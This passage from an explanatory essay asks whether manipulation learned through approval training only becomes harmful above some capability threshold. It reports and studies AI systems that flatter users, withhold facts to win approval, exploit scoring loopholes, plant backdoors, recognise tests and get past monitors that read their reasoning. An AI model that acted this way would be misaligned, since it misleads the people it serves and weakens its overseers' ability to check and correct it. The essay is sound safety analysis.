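Greater suspicion also has a drawback. Suppose the second step is so likely to fail that the assistant should stop after the first. A suspicious rater gives the silent log a low score, so training may favour attempting the second step just to leave a record. Lang and colleagues call it "overjustification" when an assistant reassures the rater in a way that makes the outcome worse. They compare it with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting reviewing last week's work and leaves no time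 to discuss what to do next.

They also prove a more general result for cases in which the same events always look the same to the rater. Suppose the best behaviour does not look best to the rater. Then the behaviour that training favours must cause more overestimation than the best behaviour would, sacrifice real value to avoid being underestimated, or do both.

A developer can try to correct for this by giving the training process information about what the rater could and could not see. This led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulated cases, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, different sets of preferences would have produced the same ratings, so the developer could not have identified the rater's actual preferences even with unlimited ratings.

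### Why there may be no plan to find

Some checks examine the model's internal activity or written reasoning instead of its answer. One such check is a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity and predicts whether an output is bad. An earlier study used a probe on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen bad example higher than a randomly chosen good one, was 99.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

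Wen and colleagues tried an improved version of this probe on their own programming model, where it did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the deliberately trained model had to behave differently with and without its trigger, so its internal activity had to differ too. Approval training gave the programming model no such trigger, so it may have produced right and wrong programs in much the same way. The failure of one kind of probe doesn't prove this, because another kind might have found a difference.

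Written reasoning may reveal nothing for a similar reason. A model that manipulates strategically may write down its prediction of how someone will react, but selected manipulation needs no such prediction. Suppose a model praises the nurse's covering letter because praise has scored well, and does not detect that the registration is missing. Its reasoning might sincerely describe the letter as warm and well organised, and a monitor looking for an intention to mislead would find none.

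In the reading task, the answerer usually lacked the information needed to identify the right answer. It could mislead a rater without having the right answer to hide, so a probe for hidden knowledge would have had nothing to detect in most cases.

A capable model could be easier to catch if it states in its reasoning what it is doing. A monitor reading the 14-billion-parameter programming model's reasoning would have missed its early use of a loophole but caught its later use, when the model wrote openly about it. Monitors would lose this advantage if more capable models stopped writing down what they were doing, or kept acting on their habits without stating a reason.

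Checking outcomes doesn't require finding a plan in the model's reasoning. A developer could take 200 approved answers from before training and 200 from after it, and pay experts to spend an hour checking each. If 20% of the first group and 35% of the second were wrong, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. Wen and colleagues found their effect in a similar way, by comparing quick verdicts with reliable ones. But this method works only where a slow check can establish the answer, which it can't for questions such as whether somebody should leave their husband.

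### Does checking improve as models do?

Developers hope that AI can also help raters. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. The stronger model may become better at misleading its checkers, but the checkers can improve too.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared the two trends using four games between language models. In each game, one side tries to get past a checker. The researchers gave every model a separate rating for each role on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The checker's chance of winning is

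1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G is the checker's rating in that game and H is its opponent's. Equal ratings give the checker a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it about 9%. They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on a public chatbot leaderboard, to see how much general capability helped each side:

| Game | Which side gained more from general capability | Estimated success of checking when the general gap is 400 points |
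|---|---|---|
| Debate, in which a judge chooses between two debaters | The judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which villagers look for a hidden killer | The villagers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, in which a reviewer looks for a planted flaw | The model planting the flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames, in which a monitor tries to contain an AI | The monitor | 9.4% |

The estimates are discouraging, even though they assume the best possible chain of checkers, where each model can supervise a slightly stronger one. The figure for debate looks better only because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

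But capability helped the checker more than the answerer in three of the four games. Suppose each point of general rating adds one point to the checker's skill and half a point to the answerer's. If they start level and both gain 200 general points, the checker ends up 100 points ahead and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 64%. On these trends, checking becomes easier if both sides improve together, and the danger is that the answerer gets far ahead of its checker.

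Backdoor Code is the exception. Stronger models were more likely to plant a flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to escape notice than those from weaker models. Even the strongest models got past the weakest reviewers only about half the time. The 10% estimate must therefore come from extending the trend beyond the games the models played.

These results apply only loosely to selected manipulation, because Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive rather than training them on the checker's verdicts. The leaderboard is also an imperfect measure of capability, because its ratings come from users' votes between chatbot answers, and a model might gain points partly by pleasing people.

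### Helping the raters

Developers can also narrow the gap by giving human raters an AI assistant. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an early test in which people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone and better than they did without help. This suggested that people could use a model's knowledge without accepting all its mistakes.

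The kind of help people get affects how much they rely on it when checking AI answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Combining human and AI ratings based on the AI rater's confidence also worked better than using either alone.

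A newer trial, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people judge better when they hear both sides. Non-experts chose between a true and a false statement about a technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, and the participants chose again. In a comparison meant to resemble ordinary approval training, a single copy argued for one statement, which might be the false one.

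People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with the single adviser, a change too small to be meaningful. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The gains are useful, but people still chose the wrong statement about 42% of the time after a debate, compared with 50% for guessing. The five human experiments had only 507 participants in total, so the exact figures are uncertain.

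AI judges did not benefit from debate as reliably. In one set of tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, though that could be due to chance. So a procedure that helps people think more carefully may not improve the reward models that supply most of the scores in approval training.

Carro and colleagues tested how well people judge debates between existing models. They did not train the debaters, so their trial doesn't show what models would learn from winning. They describe two other studies, from 2026, that did train models through debate. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than a standard method that uses AI feedback. Wells and colleagues found that a weaker AI judge helped models become more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

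## Does capability set a starting point for the risk or only its degree?

A rater misses a misleading answer when the model is too far ahead of the rater, which can happen at almost any level of capability. Models below some level might still be too weak to do serious harm by misleading raters.

Let H(c) be the expected harm from selected manipulation by an answerer of capability c, with the training method, raters and users held fixed. Capability sets a starting point for the risk if H(c) is negligible below some level c* and more than negligible above it. It sets only the degree if H(c) is already more than negligible in the weakest models that people would use as answerers, however much it changes as capability increases.

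A sudden jump in harm is therefore not enough to show that the risk starts at a certain level of capability. If flattery harms 20 users in a million at one model size and 500 in a million at the next, the rate has risen 25-fold, but the smaller model was already harming people. Whether a rate is negligible also depends on how many people use the model. A harm that affects one user in a million would probably affect no one in a pilot with 1,000 users, but it would have affected about 500 of ChatGPT's weekly users in spring 2025.

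The best evidence for a starting point would come from training a series of models of varying capability on approval, with plenty of samples and some raters who reward harmful answers. Capability would set a starting point if only the stronger models learned anything harmful, and if that threshold didn't move when the researchers drew more samples or gave partial credit. If the weakest usable models also learned to give harmful answers, capability would set only the degree of risk. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model suggests that capability sets only the degree, because it learned harmful ways to please raters, though its users were simulated.

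The risk has a trivial starting point, because a model that can't write coherent text can't flatter anyone. Defenders of a capability limit have to show that the risk starts well above that level.

### How steady improvement can look like a threshold

Imagine an exploit that works only if the model makes five particular moves in one answer. Each move appears with probability q, independently of the others, so the whole exploit appears with probability q⁵. The chance that it turns up at least once in N samples is

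1 − (1 − q⁵)^N.

The figures below are an illustration, not a measurement:

| Probability of each move (q) | 100 samples | 10,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | under 0.01% | 0.3% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 22% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 100 samples, doubling q from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the chance from about 22% to over 99%. A researcher comparing two such models might conclude that the stronger one had crossed a threshold, even though each move had only become twice as likely.

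Taking more samples lowers the apparent capability threshold. The chance that the exploit appears passes 50% at a q of about 0.37 with 100 samples, 0.15 with 10,000 and 0.06 with a million. A threshold found in a small experiment may therefore be much too high for an assistant that millions of people rate. Simple exploits have very low thresholds even in small experiments. An exploit that takes only one move, such as opening with a compliment, has an even chance of appearing in 100 samples when q is 0.007.

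If raters also reward each move separately, as in the earlier six-move example, much of the apparent threshold disappears.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about the same effect in AI capabilities generally. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and it appears suddenly above some scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that for tasks a model learns from a few examples in its prompt, this means performance is no better than chance up to a certain scale and then rises well above chance.

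Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model earns a mark only if all five digits of a sum are right. Its score is then roughly q⁵, where q is its accuracy on each digit, so the score can rise sharply while q improves steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted earlier results with smoother measures, they mostly found gradual curves.

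*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an even simpler version. A skill z grows with model size s as

z = a·log s + b,

and a test records only whether z is above a cut-off. Suppose z rises from 5 at 10 billion parameters to 6 at 100 billion. A cut-off of 5.5 produces a jump at about 32 billion parameters, and a cut-off of 4.5 produces one at about 3 billion, although the skill itself never jumps.

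Several replies argue that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on multiple-choice exams using three measures, two of them smooth, including the probability that the model gave to the right option. All three scores improved markedly once the model's pretraining loss, its average error at predicting text, fell below a certain point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several smooth measures at once, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for some real jumps.

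The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to how Schaeffer and colleagues decided what counts as a jump. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, the total gain of 85 points divided by the median step of 10. That score is too low to count as a jump, even though most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% one.

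In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained from different random starting points fell into two distinct groups on an addition task, even on a continuous measure of performance. So whether a model of a given size has an ability may depend partly on chance. If that also holds for manipulative tactics, a developer who finds none in one small model can't be sure that another model of the same size will lack them too.

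This dispute is about whether abilities appear suddenly, so resolving it would not show whether weaker models are harmless. Approval training also has cut-offs built in, because a rater either notices an error or misses it, and a thumbs-up records only the result. As a model's wrong arguments gradually become more plausible, its score may hardly change until they are good enough to get past the rater. Training then starts to reinforce them.

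That jump is in the reward the model receives, so a smoother graph wouldn't remove it. With many raters of differing skill, though, the jump would be spread over a range of capability. Real jumps do seem to happen, as in the simulations where the intended reward dropped sharply at a certain network size, but the harm can already be too high before the jump.

### Each tactic has its own minimum

Capability does set thresholds for individual tactics, because they require different skills. Praise needs little more than fluent text. Telling anxious readers less than confident ones requires the model to detect some sign of anxiety. Keeping up a false story over several weeks requires memory and consistency, and a model without them will practically never manage it, however many samples training draws.

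Even these minimums are hard to determine. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes Lu and colleagues' view that supposedly emergent abilities are combinations of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. If new tactics are also combinations of old skills, a model may be closer to being able to use a tactic than its past answers suggest. A weak model can also use a tactic such as omission by accident, through incompetence, as in the nurse's covering letter.

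Each new tactic adds to the manipulation that easier tactics already produce. Suppose a weak model starts with 91% honest answers and 9% flattery, and flattery scores β higher than honesty. At the optimum of the KL formula, 21% of its answers are flattery. A stronger model starts with 90% honest answers, 9% flattery and 1% omissions tailored to the reader, which score 3β higher than honesty. At its optimum, 67% of answers are honest, 18% are flattery and 15% are tailored omissions.

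For the people using these models, capability changes the degree of the risk, because about a fifth of the weak model's answers were already manipulative. The risk would appear to have a starting point if we counted only tailored omissions, since the weak model produced none. The stronger model even flatters slightly less than the weak one.

### When a model can predict its rater

The shift from selected to strategic manipulation is the best candidate for a more serious threshold. If the nurse mentions that her application is due tonight and that she has already been turned down twice, a model that can represent its rater might predict that she will react badly to hearing that a registration is missing, and not mention it for that reason. If it does so to serve a goal of its own, the manipulation is strategic.

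Prediction makes manipulation more flexible, because the model can adapt to a reader unlike any in its training or accept some disapproval now to gain influence later. It also makes manipulation harder to correct. When Beigi and colleagues stopped rewarding their programming model for exploiting loopholes, it largely stopped doing so within 20 training steps. A model with a goal of its own might instead behave well under the new score and return to manipulation when it predicts that nobody is checking.

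Strategic manipulation has a starting point, since a model that can't predict people's reactions can't choose its words for the effect it expects them to have. But predicting reactions isn't enough. Good teachers predict how their pupils will react and use this to explain things better. To manipulate, the model also needs a goal that misleading someone would serve, and greater capability doesn't automatically give it one.

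The boundary is also unlikely to be sharp. The 14-billion-parameter programming model went from using a loophole without knowing it to using it knowingly within about a hundred steps, without getting any bigger. An assistant could also rely on habit for most of an answer and on prediction for one sentence. So the shift adds a new cause of manipulation, which has its own starting point, to harm that selection may already have been causing. It raises the degree of the overall risk, possibly by a lot.

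Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models, contains a threshold for something close to this shift. Google describes the threshold, which covers "stealth and situational awareness", as a baseline above which misalignment risks may begin to arise. A model reaches it if it can understand its own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

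In October 2026, Google wrote that it could not rule out that its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, was approaching this level before safeguards. The blogger thezvi quotes that finding in *Gemini 4 Argon* and adds that Argon is much better than its predecessors at recognising tests. It can also often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning, though this makes it worse at hard tasks. This suggests that some of the abilities needed for strategic manipulation are appearing well before superhuman AI, though it doesn't show that Argon manipulates its users.

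### Thresholds in developers' rules

Developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added one for harmful manipulation to the third version of its framework. Under the current version, 3.1, a model reaches this threshold when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" as people interact with it in certain high-stakes situations. These changes must also result in additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

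Google treats this as a misuse risk, meaning that somebody deliberately uses the model to harm others. When training selects for manipulation, there may be no such person. The nurse asked an honest question, and the developers wanted her to get a good answer. The framework's section on misalignment doesn't fit well either, because it mainly covers models that might undermine human control. Google has introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe, though it has not yet set one for manipulation.

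Google has safety measures beyond the framework, including tests for sycophancy. According to thezvi, the safety report for Argon includes sycophancy results, though he complains that Google compared Argon with whichever older model made it look better. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still assesses manipulation under misuse, and it covers specification gaming and cheating in a separate alignment assessment.

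OpenAI used to treat persuasion as a matter of degree, grading it from "low" to "critical" in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. Recent models had reached "medium" by April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). That month, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the first version and dropped both the persuasion category and the "low" and "medium" grades.

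OpenAI said the framework covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The risks it tracks must also be plausible, measurable, new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit these criteria and that many of the problems it raises need solutions from society as a whole. The company now handles persuasion mainly through its usage policies, misuse investigations and the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave.

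Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), said that OpenAI seemed to be moving away from treating persuasion as a core risk. But a few months later, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) listed persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of critical risk.

OpenAI's criteria suit sudden disasters but are poorly suited to harm that builds up. Suppose flattering advice seriously injures one user in 10,000 each year, perhaps by encouraging them to stop a treatment. Among 500 million users, that would be 50,000 people, many more than OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires. The risk might still not meet the criteria, because the injuries would be spread over a year and OpenAI could retrain the model.

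OpenAI published the revised framework on 15 April 2025, ten days before it finished rolling out the flattering GPT-4o update. The old persuasion category probably wouldn't have caught the problem either, because we can infer little about how readily a model agrees with people from its ability to change their minds.

OpenAI is changing these rules again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, though OpenAI still used the framework's thresholds in September to classify its new Astra model. At the end of October, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

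### Does a test on request cover what a model does unasked?

Rules like these rely partly on inability arguments, which are arguments that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. An inability case is a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use) based on such an argument. Google DeepMind has made one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

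By the same reasoning, a model that reaches none of the thresholds is acceptable under Google's framework because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the risks. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked.

This is a good argument against the risk of strategic manipulation and deliberate misuse. If a model can't manipulate people when skilled testers ask it to and help it as much as they can, it probably can't do so on its own initiative. People who misuse a model will look for its worst behaviour, so what it can do matters more than what it usually does. The testing has to be thorough. OpenAI tries to use the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses, but it still treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower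 bound on what the model can do.

The same tests can more easily miss manipulation that training selects for. In the five-move illustration, an exploit with a q of 0.1 appears once in 100,000 answers. A tester who draws 100 answers has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it, but a training run that draws a million will almost certainly produce it. If raters like it, the trained model may use it often. A test done before approval training is therefore weak evidence about the trained model.

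Testing the finished model helps, but the result can depend on how the test is worded. A safety-trained model may refuse when asked to manipulate a nervous applicant, yet flatter her when she asks about her letter. OpenAI's solution to refusals may require a separate variant of the model. If that variant hasn't been through the same approval training, it may lack the habits that this training selected for.

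A developer also has to recognize when a model needs a new test. Google reassesses a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if that could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. OpenAI's framework covers an incremental update if its capabilities have increased unexpectedly and significantly. But a developer can make a model much more flattering by changing the weights of its reward signals, without making it more capable, so a rule based on capability gains could fail to trigger a new test.

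Tests that ask a model to manipulate can also exaggerate the risk, because a model that writes a very persuasive plea for money on request may never manipulate anyone unless asked. Some developers therefore measure what a model tends to do separately from what it can do. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports "concerning propensities" and "dual-use capabilities" in different sections. Google DeepMind (2026) measured both how well manipulation works and how often models attempt it. It randomly assigned participants to a model with explicit steering, a model with non-explicit steering or a comparison without AI.

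Non-explicit steering presumably means that the model has a side to promote but no instruction to manipulate. This is closer to an ordinary conversation, but users don't normally give an assistant a side to promote. A direct test of the manipulation that training selects for would give the model ordinary requests, along with the kinds of notes about users that it saw in training. Researchers could then compare its answers with those it gave before approval training.

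Such a test would be useful for weak models as well as strong ones. Google's framework includes a model's propensities in decisions about whether to accept a risk, but only after the model has reached a threshold for misalignment or AI research. That order is reasonable if a propensity is dangerous only in a capable model. But a small assistant that praises harmful decisions already has a dangerous propensity, and it might never reach one of those thresholds.

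### What is left of the superhuman threshold

The claim that oracles become dangerous only at superhuman capability is most plausible when an oracle has a goal and must steer a careful expert, who has plenty of time, towards something they would normally resist. A weak model would almost certainly fail at this, so this danger probably does begin only above some level of capability. But nothing shows that the level is superhuman. Human fraudsters sometimes deceive careful people, and frontier models can already out-persuade champion debaters in writing, though winning an argument is easier than deceiving somebody who is checking every claim.

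Most people who use an assistant can check far less than such an expert. The assistant only needs to exceed what they can check, which takes much less capability than surpassing the best human minds. Someone who wants to hear that it is safe to skip their medication may not be on guard at all, and a small model can tell them that.
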